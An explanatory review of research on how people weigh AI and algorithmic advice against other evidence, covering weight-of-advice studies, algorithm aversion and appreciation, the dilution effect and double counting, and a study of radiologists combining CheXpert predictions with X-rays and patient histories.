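# How other evidence changes the weight people give to an AI output

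## How much weight an AI output deserves once other evidence is added

People who make decisions with the help of an AI system usually have other evidence too. A doctor has the patient's history, a social worker has a case file, and a court has witnesses. This evidence can raise or lower the weight they give to the AI output, which is the score, classification, match or recommendation that an AI system or statistical algorithm gives to a human decision-maker. Blending means giving someone an AI output together with other information, either side by side or already combined into one recommendation.

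A driver expects her trip to the airport to take 40 minutes, but her navigation app estimates 60. How far she should move towards 60 depends on how good her guesses and the app's estimates usually are. If a friend who has just driven the same road tells her how long it took, the app's estimate should count for less in her final estimate. A passenger's remark that the airport has a new car park should change nothing. The effect of a traffic report on the radio depends on whether it draws on the same data as the app.

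A loss of weight is any fall in an AI output's influence when other information is added. The loss can be a correct response or a mistake, and you can't tell which from its size.

### Trust, reliance and the weight of advice

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. The driver trusts the app if she believes its estimates are good, and relies on it if she leaves earlier because of it. She can do either without the other. Many people, for example, complain about their navigation app but still follow it.

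In an experiment reported in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI system. Participants who overrated their own performance relied on the system less than the others did. A tutorial that showed people their own errors corrected their self-assessment. Those who had overrated themselves then relied on the advice more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately. Although the tutorial changed how participants relied on the system, it did not change how much they said they trusted it.

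Reliance is appropriate, as He and colleagues use the term, when people follow the system where it is accurate and use their own judgment where it isn't. Overreliance means following an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. A change that makes people more sceptical of all outputs will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and extra information leads people to drop its answer in 10 cases more or less at random. About 8 of those 10 answers were right. Whether extra evidence helps therefore depends on which AI outputs people stop following, and a lower rate of agreement with the system doesn't prove that their judgment has improved.

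For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the driver starts at 40 minutes, sees the app's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the app, and 1 means she adopted its figure. These weights usually come from judge-advisor experiments, in which a participant, the "judge", writes down an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final one, often with a small payment for accuracy. To isolate the effect of the source, the experimenter can show everyone the same advice and change only its label.

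*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets of this kind, with 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.39. It was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The true average may be somewhat lower, since the analysis showed signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Fewer than 6% of the studies examined what happens when people receive several pieces of advice, so most of what psychologists know about the weight of advice comes from studies of a single piece.

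Bailey and colleagues point out that the measure normally gives a person who moves away from the advice a score of 0, the same as a person who ignores it. The ratio also becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. Nor does it show whether a person moved the right amount, since a weight of 0.5 is too much for a bad adviser and too little for an excellent one.

### Algorithmic advice that arrives alone

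Two well-known findings in research on algorithmic advice seem to be opposites. Algorithm aversion means that people give the same advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation means that they give it more.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in *Algorithm Aversion*, though their experiments measured an all-or-nothing choice, not a weight. In the first of five studies, 361 participants played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first made 15 forecasts with feedback, saw a statistical model's forecasts with feedback, or did both, while a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters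 in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that this is because people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. As an example, they say that most drivers forgive themselves for a detour that adds 20 minutes but are much less forgiving if the GPS suggested it.

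Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164). Those who believed an algorithm had produced the estimate gave it a weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for those who believed it came from other people. Participants also gave more weight to algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction, although 119 researchers in the field had predicted that people would prefer human advice about attraction. National security professionals, however, discounted advice from both sources heavily, and their forecasts with algorithmic advice were less accurate than those of lay people.

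The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues note that participants in the 2015 studies who had not yet seen any results preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. People seem fairly well disposed to algorithms at first, then rely on them less after seeing them make errors. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) saw both tendencies in the same people in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. In three experiments, 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph. They gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm" than to the average guess of 5,000 people, especially on hard pictures. When the advice was twice the true number, its weight fell by 0.11 if it came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 if it came from the algorithm.

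These studies are old by the standards of AI. Their "algorithms" were averages, regression models or just a label, and participants couldn't ask them questions. The most recent evidence also comes from simple artificial advisers, but it has a much better benchmark, which is the best people could have done with the information they had. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of a cloud of moving dots. Each participant marked a direction, rated their confidence, saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, and then marked a final direction.

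The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the right average weight was about 0.5. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.36 in one experiment and 0.35 in the other. The weight stayed below 0.5 even for an adviser that was 20% more accurate than the participant. Advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51% in the first experiment. But participants with the more accurate adviser still scored 6 points below it, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Participants also favoured advisers that expressed high confidence, even when those advisers were no more accurate than the rest.

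A lack of information about accuracy doesn't explain this. In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants beforehand how accurate they and the adviser were, and the overall quality of their weighting did not improve. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this behavior to that of someone who accepts that the adviser knows more on average, "but not in this particular case", and makes that exception a little too often.

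People favour their own view over advice from both humans and AI. This complicates the older debate, because a person who rejects an algorithm may be rejecting advice in general. Logg and colleagues found that 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two explanations that can both be true. People anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little, and they know the reasons behind their own view but not those behind the adviser's.

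Even when people see an AI output without other evidence, they weigh it against their own opinion, and they usually give it less weight than it deserves.

### When the output should lose weight

The precision of a source is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a source whose estimates scatter narrowly around the truth has high precision. If no source systematically overestimates or underestimates, and their errors are unrelated, weighting each source in proportion to its precision gives the most accurate average.

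If the driver's own guess has a precision of 1 and the app has a precision of 4, the app's typical error is half as large as hers. The app deserves a weight of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and she should plan on 56 minutes. Then the friend phones with an estimate that has a precision of 3, which raises the total to 8. The app's weight drops to 4 / 8 = 0.5, the friend's estimate gets 0.375 and her own guess gets 0.125. The app is as accurate as it was before the call, but it gets less weight because she now has more information. The variance of her final error falls from 1/5 to 1/8.

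The app's weight is still four times that of the driver's own guess, as it was before the call. A new source should reduce the weights of the old ones in proportion, so an unchanged ratio helps to show that the app has lost weight correctly. If the driver had taken all of the friend's weight from the app and kept her own guess at 0.2, the call would have been a pretext for discounting the app.

By the same rule, people can give advice much less weight than it deserves. Logg and colleagues told one group that an algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people. If those guesses are independent and about as good as the participant's own, their average has 314 times the precision of a single guess and deserves nearly all the weight. Participants gave it a weight of 0.34. They gave 0.24 to advice from one randomly chosen person, when 0.5 would have been right.

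People tend to give an AI output too little weight. Other evidence can lower the weight the output deserves, bringing it closer to the weight they already give. For example, a driver might give the app a weight of 0.4 when it deserves 0.8. Once the friend has called, the app deserves only 0.5, so 0.4 is nearly right, provided that the weight she gives the friend's figure comes out of the weight she gave her own guess.

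Once the driver also has the friend's time, the weight-of-advice formula no longer isolates the app's share. Suppose she weights everything correctly, which gives the app a weight of 0.5. If the friend's time was 40 minutes, she ends at 50, and the formula gives 0.5. If it was 60 minutes, she ends at 57.5, and the formula gives 0.875, although the app's weight is still 0.5. To find the app's own contribution, an experimenter has to vary its output while keeping everything else the same.

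### Independence

The arithmetic above assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. The app and the friend will often agree because both respond to the real traffic, but this alone doesn't make them dependent. They are dependent if, when one is wrong, the other tends to be wrong in the same direction.

The best weights change a good deal when the sources' errors are correlated. If the driver's guess still has precision 1 and the app's estimate precision 4, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the best weight for the app from 0.8 to 1. Such a correlation could arise if she looked at the same traffic map the app uses before guessing. Her guess, which had a weight of 0.2 when it was independent, then adds nothing to the app's estimate.

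The admissions model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments used the same application data that participants saw, so a participant's forecast was partly a noisier reading of the same file. People who work with AI systems are often in that position. Reading the file themselves can feel like an independent check, but it is one only to the extent that they know something the system doesn't or make different kinds of mistakes.

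### Mistakes with a yes-or-no question

Many AI outputs are evidence about a yes-or-no question, such as whether two faces match or whether a patient has a disease. Odds are easier to work with for these questions. Suppose the driver wants to know whether the main road is closed, and at first she thinks closed and open are equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1. The app then shows a closure alert. Such alerts are four times as likely when the road is closed as when it is open, so her odds that it is closed become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

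A passenger now mentions that workers resurfaced the road ten years ago. The driver would be just as likely to hear this whether the road were open or closed, so the remark is nondiagnostic. It should multiply the odds by 1 and leave the probability at 80%. She might be tempted to treat the remark as evidence for 50% and average the two figures, but that would give 65% and wrongly halve the effect of the app's alert. Psychologists call this the dilution effect and have studied it in dedicated experiments.

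Averaging worked for the length of the drive because each source gave some information about the number of minutes. An item with no bearing on the answer has a precision of zero, so a weighted average would also give it a weight of zero. With odds, adding one piece of independent evidence doesn't reduce the effect of another, so the alert multiplies the odds by 4 whatever other independent evidence there is.

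A fall to about 65% doesn't prove dilution, though. If the driver had heard something that is twice as likely when the road is open, say from a cyclist who thought he saw cars on it, the odds of a closure would correctly fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, or 67%. An observer who saw only her final answer could hardly tell dilution from a correct update.

The opposite mistake is double counting, which means treating sources that share information or errors as independent. Suppose the passenger opens the same app on his own phone and finds the same alert. The second phone repeats the first, so the probability should stay at 80%. A driver who counts it as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, gets 16 to 1 and becomes 94% sure. She now puts the chance of an open road at 6% when it is 20%. Her 94% would have been correct if the second source had been independent and just as informative. A radio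 report that draws partly on the app's data and partly on the station's own reporters should put the probability somewhere between 80% and 94%.

Double counting can easily look like caution. The app's information has counted twice, which increased its influence, yet the driver could truthfully say that the app was only half of her evidence and that a second source had confirmed it. A person's own account of having weighed an AI output against "other evidence" is therefore weak reassurance until somebody has checked where that evidence came from. Researchers have measured this error even among radiologists, who are careful readers of evidence.

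### How the other evidence reaches the person

The same pieces of information can arrive in different arrangements, and the arrangement affects which mistakes are likely.

When the AI output and the other material are presented side by side, the decision-maker has to weigh and combine them herself, which leaves plenty of room for dilution and double counting. The older experiments on algorithmic advice come close to this arrangement but don't quite test it. Logg and colleagues let some participants choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person (75% chose the algorithm), but each participant then saw only the advice they had picked. Bogert and colleagues gave every participant in one experiment both algorithmic and crowd advice, but for different pictures.

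When someone merges the sources beforehand, the recipient gets a single recommendation. A formula can apply the right weights consistently, which people evidently find hard. But the recipient can't see how much of the recommendation came from the AI system or what else went into it. The airport driver has a small version of this problem. Her friend's phone may have contributed data to the app's traffic estimate. If it did, the 60 minutes already include his trip, and she will count it again when he calls.

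In the judge-advisor experiment, people always commit to an answer before they see the advice. Designers sometimes impose the same order on purpose. He and colleagues describe earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which several measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the advice did. One of these was to show the AI advice only after people had made a first decision. But a first answer also acts as an anchor. The participants of Zonca and colleagues all answered before they saw the advice, and they gave it too little weight. An order that protects people from a bad AI output may therefore reduce how much they benefit from a good one. The published weights also describe people who had already made up their minds, so someone who sees the AI output before forming a view may well give it more weight.

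A system can also give advice only when the person asks for it. This was another measure against overreliance in the work He and colleagues describe, and it appeals to experienced staff who don't want a machine's opinion on every case. But it leaves people to judge whether they need advice, and those who overrate themselves may see the least reason to ask. Bailey and colleagues found no difference in the weight people gave to optional and imposed advice, although fewer than 5% of the studies they pooled had looked at whether advice was optional.

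## The dilution effect in judgment experiments

In the 1970s psychologists began to notice that people give good evidence less weight when irrelevant information comes with it. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the earliest demonstrations, a 1975 study by Shanteau. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. Participants estimated the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box.

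After two white beads, participants' average estimate of the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box was 69.3%. It fell to 64.0% after another white bead and a red one, and to 60.6% after one more of each. Neither pair should have changed the estimate, because a white bead favors the mostly white box by 7 to 3 and a red bead favors the other box by the same ratio, so one of each cancels out. If the boxes were equally likely at the start, the correct answer was about 84% after the first two beads and stayed there. The average estimate started too low and moved further from the correct answer with each pair.

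Troutman and Shanteau returned to nondiagnostic information in a 1977 paper. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, regard it as an important forerunner of later work on judgments about people. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley began that work in 1981 with "The dilution effect". Some of their participants learned only that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and made strong predictions about his grades. Others also learned facts that people in a pretest had considered completely irrelevant, such as the number of plants he kept. They predicted grades closer to the average, sometimes much closer.

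Strictly, dilution requires the added information to be irrelevant, but Hotaling and colleagues also use the term when weak evidence reduces the effect of strong evidence that points the same way. In their example, adapted from McKenzie, Lee and Chen, one witness is confident that she saw John Smith rob a bank, and another had a poor view and saw only a man of Smith's height and race. The second testimony should strengthen the case a little because it rules out many other people, but judgments of guilt usually fall after it. Brown University (2011) describes a related "weak evidence effect", in which people who receive weak evidence for a prediction think the prediction is less likely than people who receive no evidence do. A second opinion on an AI output usually carries some information too, so a fall in reliance after one isn't dilution in the strict sense.

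### Accountability makes the effect larger

Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade point average of Robert, a student. The average at their university was about 3.0. The participants also rated how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser, on an 11-point scale where 6 was neutral. Some participants received only diagnostic information, such as that Robert studied 31 hours a week. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, that he called himself cheerful, and that he had never dated one person for more than two months.

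Tetlock and Boettger used an extra fact only if at least 80% of the people in a pretest rated it worthless for the prediction. They then checked that the facts remained worthless in combination, and that people did not read them as signs that Robert or David was average. They also told participants that they might not find the information useful, and explained which answer to give in that case.

Two more groups received relevant extra evidence. For one group it supported the original evidence (hard-working Robert also found his courses interesting), and for the other it supported the opposite conclusion. Half of all participants expected to explain their impressions in a taped interview afterwards. The other half were promised that nobody, including the experimenter, would know how they had answered.

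This table shows how far the average prediction was from the neutral answer:

| Information | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Abuse, not accountable | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| With contradictory evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

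Among people who did not have to justify themselves, irrelevant facts removed 45% of the distance for grades and 38% for abuse. Among people who did, the irrelevant facts removed 82% in both cases, so hearing about Robert's tennis and cheerfulness affected them almost as much as hearing real evidence against the prediction.

Tetlock and Boettger argue that accountability made people think in more complex ways and look for meaning in everything they had read. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability and therefore of poor grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed superficiality, and a third saw his tennis as a sign of energy that would help him study. The statistical support for this explanation is moderate. Once the researchers controlled for the complexity of people's thoughts, accountability still increased dilution in the grades task, though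 by less. The results fit less well with the more obvious explanation that people who expect questions choose safe answers near the middle of the scale. Accountable participants were no more moderate than the others when they had only diagnostic information, and they gave more extreme answers when they had further reasons to.

Officials often have to justify their decisions. If they respond as these students did, that duty could lead them to read too much into a case file and give too little weight to an AI output. Suppose an AI score raises the probability of some problem from 50% to 90%. If irrelevant details shrank that rise by the same proportion as in the grades task, an official who didn't have to justify the decision would estimate the probability at about 72%, and one who did would estimate it at about 57%. If the rule were to act above 60%, only the first official would act.

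Keeping irrelevant material out of the file would make more sense than reducing accountability. Accountable participants also responded more strongly to supporting evidence, and in earlier experiments Tetlock had found that accountability made people rely less on first impressions and be more realistic about how much they knew.

The experiment is also a limited guide to how officials behave. It had only 10 students in each condition, and they faced no penalty for a bad answer. Participants expected the interview to be about which kinds of information people use to form impressions, which may have encouraged them to use as much as they could. An official whose supervisor asks why she departed from a score would face a different kind of pressure.

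### Why irrelevant facts weaken a judgment

Shanteau's results suggest that people average evidence when they should add it up. That mistake would take the driver from 80% to 65%. If averaging causes the dilution effect, any neutral item should dilute any strong one, regardless of the subject or who supplies it.

*Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) tested averaging with pictures, which leave little room for misunderstandings about language. Nineteen students sorted faces into two families by their resemblance to the head of each family. The faces were computer blends of the two men, with the top and bottom halves blended separately so that each half gave weak, medium or strong evidence.

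Participants were often less accurate with a whole face than with its stronger half alone, even though both halves pointed to the same family. The loss was largest when a weak half accompanied a strong one, and it was larger when the researchers shifted the halves apart. This is dilution in the broad sense, since the weak half did carry information. Combining the evidence correctly would have made participants more accurate with both halves, so the result supports the view that they averaged the two. But two weak halves together produced more accurate answers than one, which simple averaging does not explain, because the average of two equal items is no stronger than either.

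An average that includes a neutral starting opinion can produce both results. If a strong item scores 8, a weak item 2 and the starting opinion 0, the strong item alone gives an average of 4, and adding the weak one lowers it to 3.3. One weak item gives an average of 1, and adding a second raises it to 1.3. Hotaling and colleagues prefer another model, in which people repeatedly sample evidence from the top half, the bottom half or the whole face until they have enough to decide.

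Nisbett and his colleagues had a different explanation, based on resemblance. People predict poor grades for someone who studies 3 hours a week because he fits their stereotype of a lazy student. The plants and the tennis aren't part of that stereotype, so he fits it less well once people hear about them. If so, an irrelevant detail that fits the stereotype shouldn't weaken the prediction, and might even strengthen it.

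Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found this pattern in two experiments, where nondiagnostic details could weaken the prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical they were of the category. Averaging alone can't easily explain why a nondiagnostic detail would strengthen a prediction. But resemblance doesn't explain the bead results well. Six beads of which 67% are white look more like a sample from a 70% white box than two white beads do, so resemblance should if anything have raised the estimates, but they fell.

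A third possibility is that participants are being reasonable. People rarely mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so a participant who reads about Robert's dating history may assume that the researcher included it for a reason. Tetlock and Boettger take this possibility seriously and predict that the effect has a limit. A fact about methane storms on Jupiter, for example, should have no influence, because nobody could connect it with Robert's grades.

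If dilution occurs because people assume, as they would in conversation, that everything they are told is relevant, it should disappear when they have reason to doubt that assumption. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, gave participants positive or negative information about a product, with or without irrelevant details. They warned half of the participants that some of the information might not matter, and observed no dilution among those they had warned.

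Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed the original study's data, found weak support, if any, for the conversational explanation, and prefers a motivational one. He also notes that dilution occurs outside the laboratory, for example in accounting audits, where auditors have to consider that the other side may be trying to deceive them. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the original study and described limits of the motivational explanation.

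The dilution effect probably has several causes. People may assume that they are told facts because the facts are relevant, but that can hardly explain the result with beads, which seemed to come out of the box by chance. Resemblance is most useful as an explanation where people have a stereotype to compare with. The cause matters in practice because a warning that some facts are irrelevant would help people who assume relevance, but might do little for people who average the evidence.

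### Testimony in a murder case

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to reduce the conversational cue by letting witnesses supply the irrelevant facts. Participants played jurors in a simplified version of a real Paris case, in which a man called Siem was accused of assaulting another man, who fell and died. They estimated the probability that Siem had committed the assault before and after reading more evidence. The diagnostic evidence was that Siem had quarrelled with the victim about drugs and threatened him several times. The nondiagnostic evidence was that Siem took long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes.

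The first study included 185 people after exclusions. Some read the evidence as witness testimony, and others read it as information without a source. For those who read testimony, the average estimate rose from 59% to 66% with the diagnostic evidence alone, but fell from 63% to 61% when irrelevant evidence was added. For those who read information without a source, it rose by 9 points with the diagnostic evidence alone and by 5 points with both kinds.

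Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution occurs even when the experimenter isn't the apparent source, but their evidence is modest. In the groups without witnesses, the final estimates were almost identical, at 70% and 69%, and the rises differed mostly because the groups had started at different estimates. The setting also didn't completely remove the conversational cue. The researchers told participants that they had shortened the story a great deal, so a juror could still wonder why they had kept the detail about Siem's clothes.

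In a second study, 100 people estimated how convinced a juror would be of Siem's guilt. When a respected social worker reported the threats, the average estimate rose from 57% to 72%. It then fell to 64% when a drug user with a serious personality disorder gave irrelevant testimony about the clothes and the walk. With the witnesses reversed, the drug user's report of the threats lowered the estimate from 64% to 56%, and the social worker's irrelevant testimony then made no significant difference. The researchers infer that irrelevant information from a reliable source doesn't dilute. But in this version the report of the threats hadn't made Siem look guiltier, so there was no increase for the social worker's testimony to dilute.

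Participants' comments suggest another reason for caution. Of the 50 people who read the social worker's account of the threats, 13 thought that adding the unreliable witness would make a difference and 11 thought it would not. One remarked that the prosecution might lose credibility by calling someone with nothing of substance to say. That inference is plausible, since a prosecutor with a strong case has little need for such a witness. The decision to present a fact can therefore reveal something about the case even when the fact is irrelevant to guilt.

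### When the diagnostic item was overrated

These studies mostly compare people who received an irrelevant item with people who didn't. A gap between the groups shows that at least one group is wrong, but not which one. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the usual gap in five experiments and then asked which judgments were accurate.

*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, an earlier paper on this research, explains the method. Participants saw simple perceptual material and judged how many times more likely the evidence was under one answer than under the other (the likelihood ratio). The researchers could then compare each judgment with the correct value. Participants overrated a diagnostic item when it stood alone, because of how they treated the missing evidence, but judged accurately when a nondiagnostic item was added.

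In the bead study, by contrast, people had already underrated the evidence, and the irrelevant beads made their estimates worse. Giving evidence less weight can therefore make estimates worse in one task and accidentally improve them in another. Nobody knows which happened with the predictions of Robert's grades, because the researchers had no true value to compare them with.

The basic finding has held up in larger samples. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies in which a total of 2,535 participants judged the moral character of people who had behaved well or badly. Irrelevant details made judgments of both groups less extreme, and the effect was more robust for those who had behaved badly.

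### From beads to AI outputs

The diagnostic items in these experiments were beads, faces, study habits, threats and descriptions of behaviour, not AI outputs. The claim that irrelevant information would also dilute an AI output is therefore an inference.

The inference is most plausible if people average the evidence. The AI output would then be like any other strong item of evidence, and a neutral fact in the file would pull the final judgment towards the middle. If dilution comes from resemblance instead, it would depend heavily on the form of the output. A label such as "high risk" brings a type of person to mind, and the details in a file can make someone look less like that type. A bare probability may not bring any type to mind. It also gives people a figure they can repeat, unlike an impression of a lazy student.

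The conversational explanation suggests that it matters how the other information got onto the screen. If a user knows that software copied every field from an old database, she has less reason to search the fields for meaning, because nobody judged them relevant. If a designer or colleague chose a few facts to show beside the output, the user may reasonably assume that they matter. Files also rarely contain anything as absurd as storms on Jupiter, and an official under pressure to explain herself can easily turn a previous address or a remark about someone's manner into a reason.

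An experiment could test for the dilution effect using old loan applications whose outcomes are known. Participants would estimate the chance that each borrower repaid. Some would see only the output of an AI with a known record of accuracy. Others would also see details that had no connection with repayment in the lender's records, which is a stricter test of irrelevance than asking people whether the details seem relevant. A third group would see only the details, to check that they don't affect estimates by themselves.

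The experimenter would show some participants an output of 90% and others an output of 10% for the same application. The difference between their final estimates measures how much the output influenced them. Suppose the estimates differ by 60 points when participants see only the output, and by 40 when they also see the irrelevant details. The details have then reduced the output's influence by a third. This reduction is a mistake if the output alone should have produced a difference of 80 points, but it corrects an overreaction if the difference should have been 40.

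Other groups would see the same figures attributed to an experienced banker. If both sources lost the same share of their influence, the effect would not be specific to AI. The experimenter could also tell some participants that software had imported the details automatically, and others that a manager had selected them. If dilution appeared only with the manager, that would support the conversational explanation. Asking half the participants to defend their estimates to a supervisor would show whether accountability enlarges the effect here too.

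Because people already tend to give algorithmic advice too little weight, dilution would probably add to underreliance more often than it cured overreliance.

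## Radiologists who combine AI predictions with X-rays and patient histories

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray with AI help has to combine what she sees in the image, what she knows of the patient's history, and the AI's prediction. The AI usually works from the same image but without the history, so its prediction partly repeats what she sees in the image and may leave out information from the history.

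Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well 227 professional radiologists combine AI predictions with X-rays and patient histories. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their own assessments towards them, but on average they became no more accurate.

### The experiment

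The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Participants always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI prediction, the clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays that gave a probability for each of several findings. Participants knew that it used only the X-ray.

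For each finding, the radiologists marked a probability on a slider and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart and the tissue around it.

Most participants (159) assessed 60 patients once, 15 in each condition. This design measures average effects, but not how the same person would judge the same X-ray with and without the AI. So 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group assessed 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between sessions to help them forget their earlier assessments. The break seems to have worked, because AI predictions from an earlier session had no visible effect on later assessments of the same patient. Another 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients first without the AI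 prediction and then with it.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the judgments of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai as the reference standard. The specialists read every case together with its history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could be wrong.

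### What the AI prediction and the history changed

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking patients perfectly. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best combination of a radiologist's own reading and the AI prediction would have scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists.

The radiologists didn't achieve that gain. This table shows how far their probabilities were from the AI's and from the specialists' verdict, in percentage points:

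| | Distance from the AI | Distance from the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| Change with the AI prediction | −4.0 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Change with the history | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| Additional change with both | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |

The AI prediction reduced the gap between the radiologists' answers and its own by almost a fifth, but it didn't bring their answers closer to the specialists' answers. Readings with the prediction also took about 4% longer. The patient history, by contrast, reduced the gap between the radiologists' answers and the specialists' by about 4%.

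Clinical history did not detectably change the weight radiologists gave to the AI. Seeing the prediction moved them 4.0 points closer to the AI without the history and 3.8 points closer with it. Given the margin of error, the history could have reduced this shift by up to about a fifth. Under the odds rule, the shift should stay roughly the same if the history is independent of the image. However, distance from the AI measures weight only indirectly, and it can't show whether radiologists gave the AI the right weight in each case.

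Both the AI's lead and the benefit of the history depend on the reference standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialists' assessments with the consensus of other participants who had seen the history, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists. When they used the consensus of participants who had seen only X-rays, the history no longer improved accuracy. That is partly to be expected, since those participants couldn't take the history into account. But it also means that some of the measured benefit could be agreement among people who had read the same notes. The lack of an average benefit from the AI depends less on the standard, although there was a very small improvement when the standard was the specialists' average probability, without rounding to yes or no.

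The average includes both cases where the AI prediction helped and cases where it did harm. Predictions helped when they gave a finding a probability below 20%, meaning it was very likely absent. They made radiologists less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the scale. Too few predictions were above 80% to say much about the effect of confident predictions that a finding was present.

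AI help also improved the answers of radiologists who had been uncertain without it, and worsened the answers of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This comparison is less reliable than the comparison by AI prediction, because only this one is affected by how people's readings vary from one occasion to the next. A radiologist who gave an unusual answer the first time would probably give a more ordinary one the second time, even without an AI.

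The radiologists relied too little on the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent. In those cases, it did better alone than radiologists who had seen its prediction. When it was uncertain, they relied on it too much and would have done better without seeing its prediction.

### The belief-updating model

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know which mistakes would produce this pattern. They used a model that the economist David Grether developed to describe how people depart from correct updating. It works with the logarithm of the odds, so that pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying:

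log(p / (1 − p)) = b × log(P(A | present, s) / P(A | absent, s)) + d × log(q / (1 − q))

- p is the probability the radiologist gives after seeing the AI prediction.
- q is the probability of the finding given only her own information. The researchers took this from her answer without the AI.
- A is the AI prediction. P(A | present, s) is the chance of getting that prediction if the finding is present, and P(A | absent, s) is the chance if it is absent. The ratio of the two is the strength of the AI's evidence.
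- s is the part of her own information that she takes into account when she judges how much the AI prediction adds.
- b is the weight she gives to the AI's evidence, and d is the weight she gives to her own.

For a radiologist who combines the evidence correctly, b and d both equal 1 and s includes everything she has seen. If b is smaller than d, she underweights the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. If s is empty, she double counts evidence because she treats the prediction as if it had no connection with the image in front of her. They call this signal dependence neglect.

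The researchers estimated the weights from 11,420 pairs of answers, each from one radiologist who had judged the same patient with and without the AI. To estimate what the right answer would have been, they trained a separate statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from both the radiologist's own answers and the AI predictions. A radiologist's reading can vary by chance, so they used other radiologists' readings of the same case to correct for that noise.

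The version with an empty s fit the data far better than the two in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. In this version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4, so a radiologist who started at 50% would have ended at 59% instead of 80%.

The figure of 0.26 doesn't by itself prove that radiologists underweighted the AI. Evidence that overlaps with what a person already knows deserves less than full weight, so a low b could be a rough correction for the overlap. But b was also well below 1 (0.25 and 0.53) in the two versions that count only what the AI added to the radiologist's own reading. It is therefore safer to conclude that radiologists gave the AI too little weight than to rely on any exact figure.

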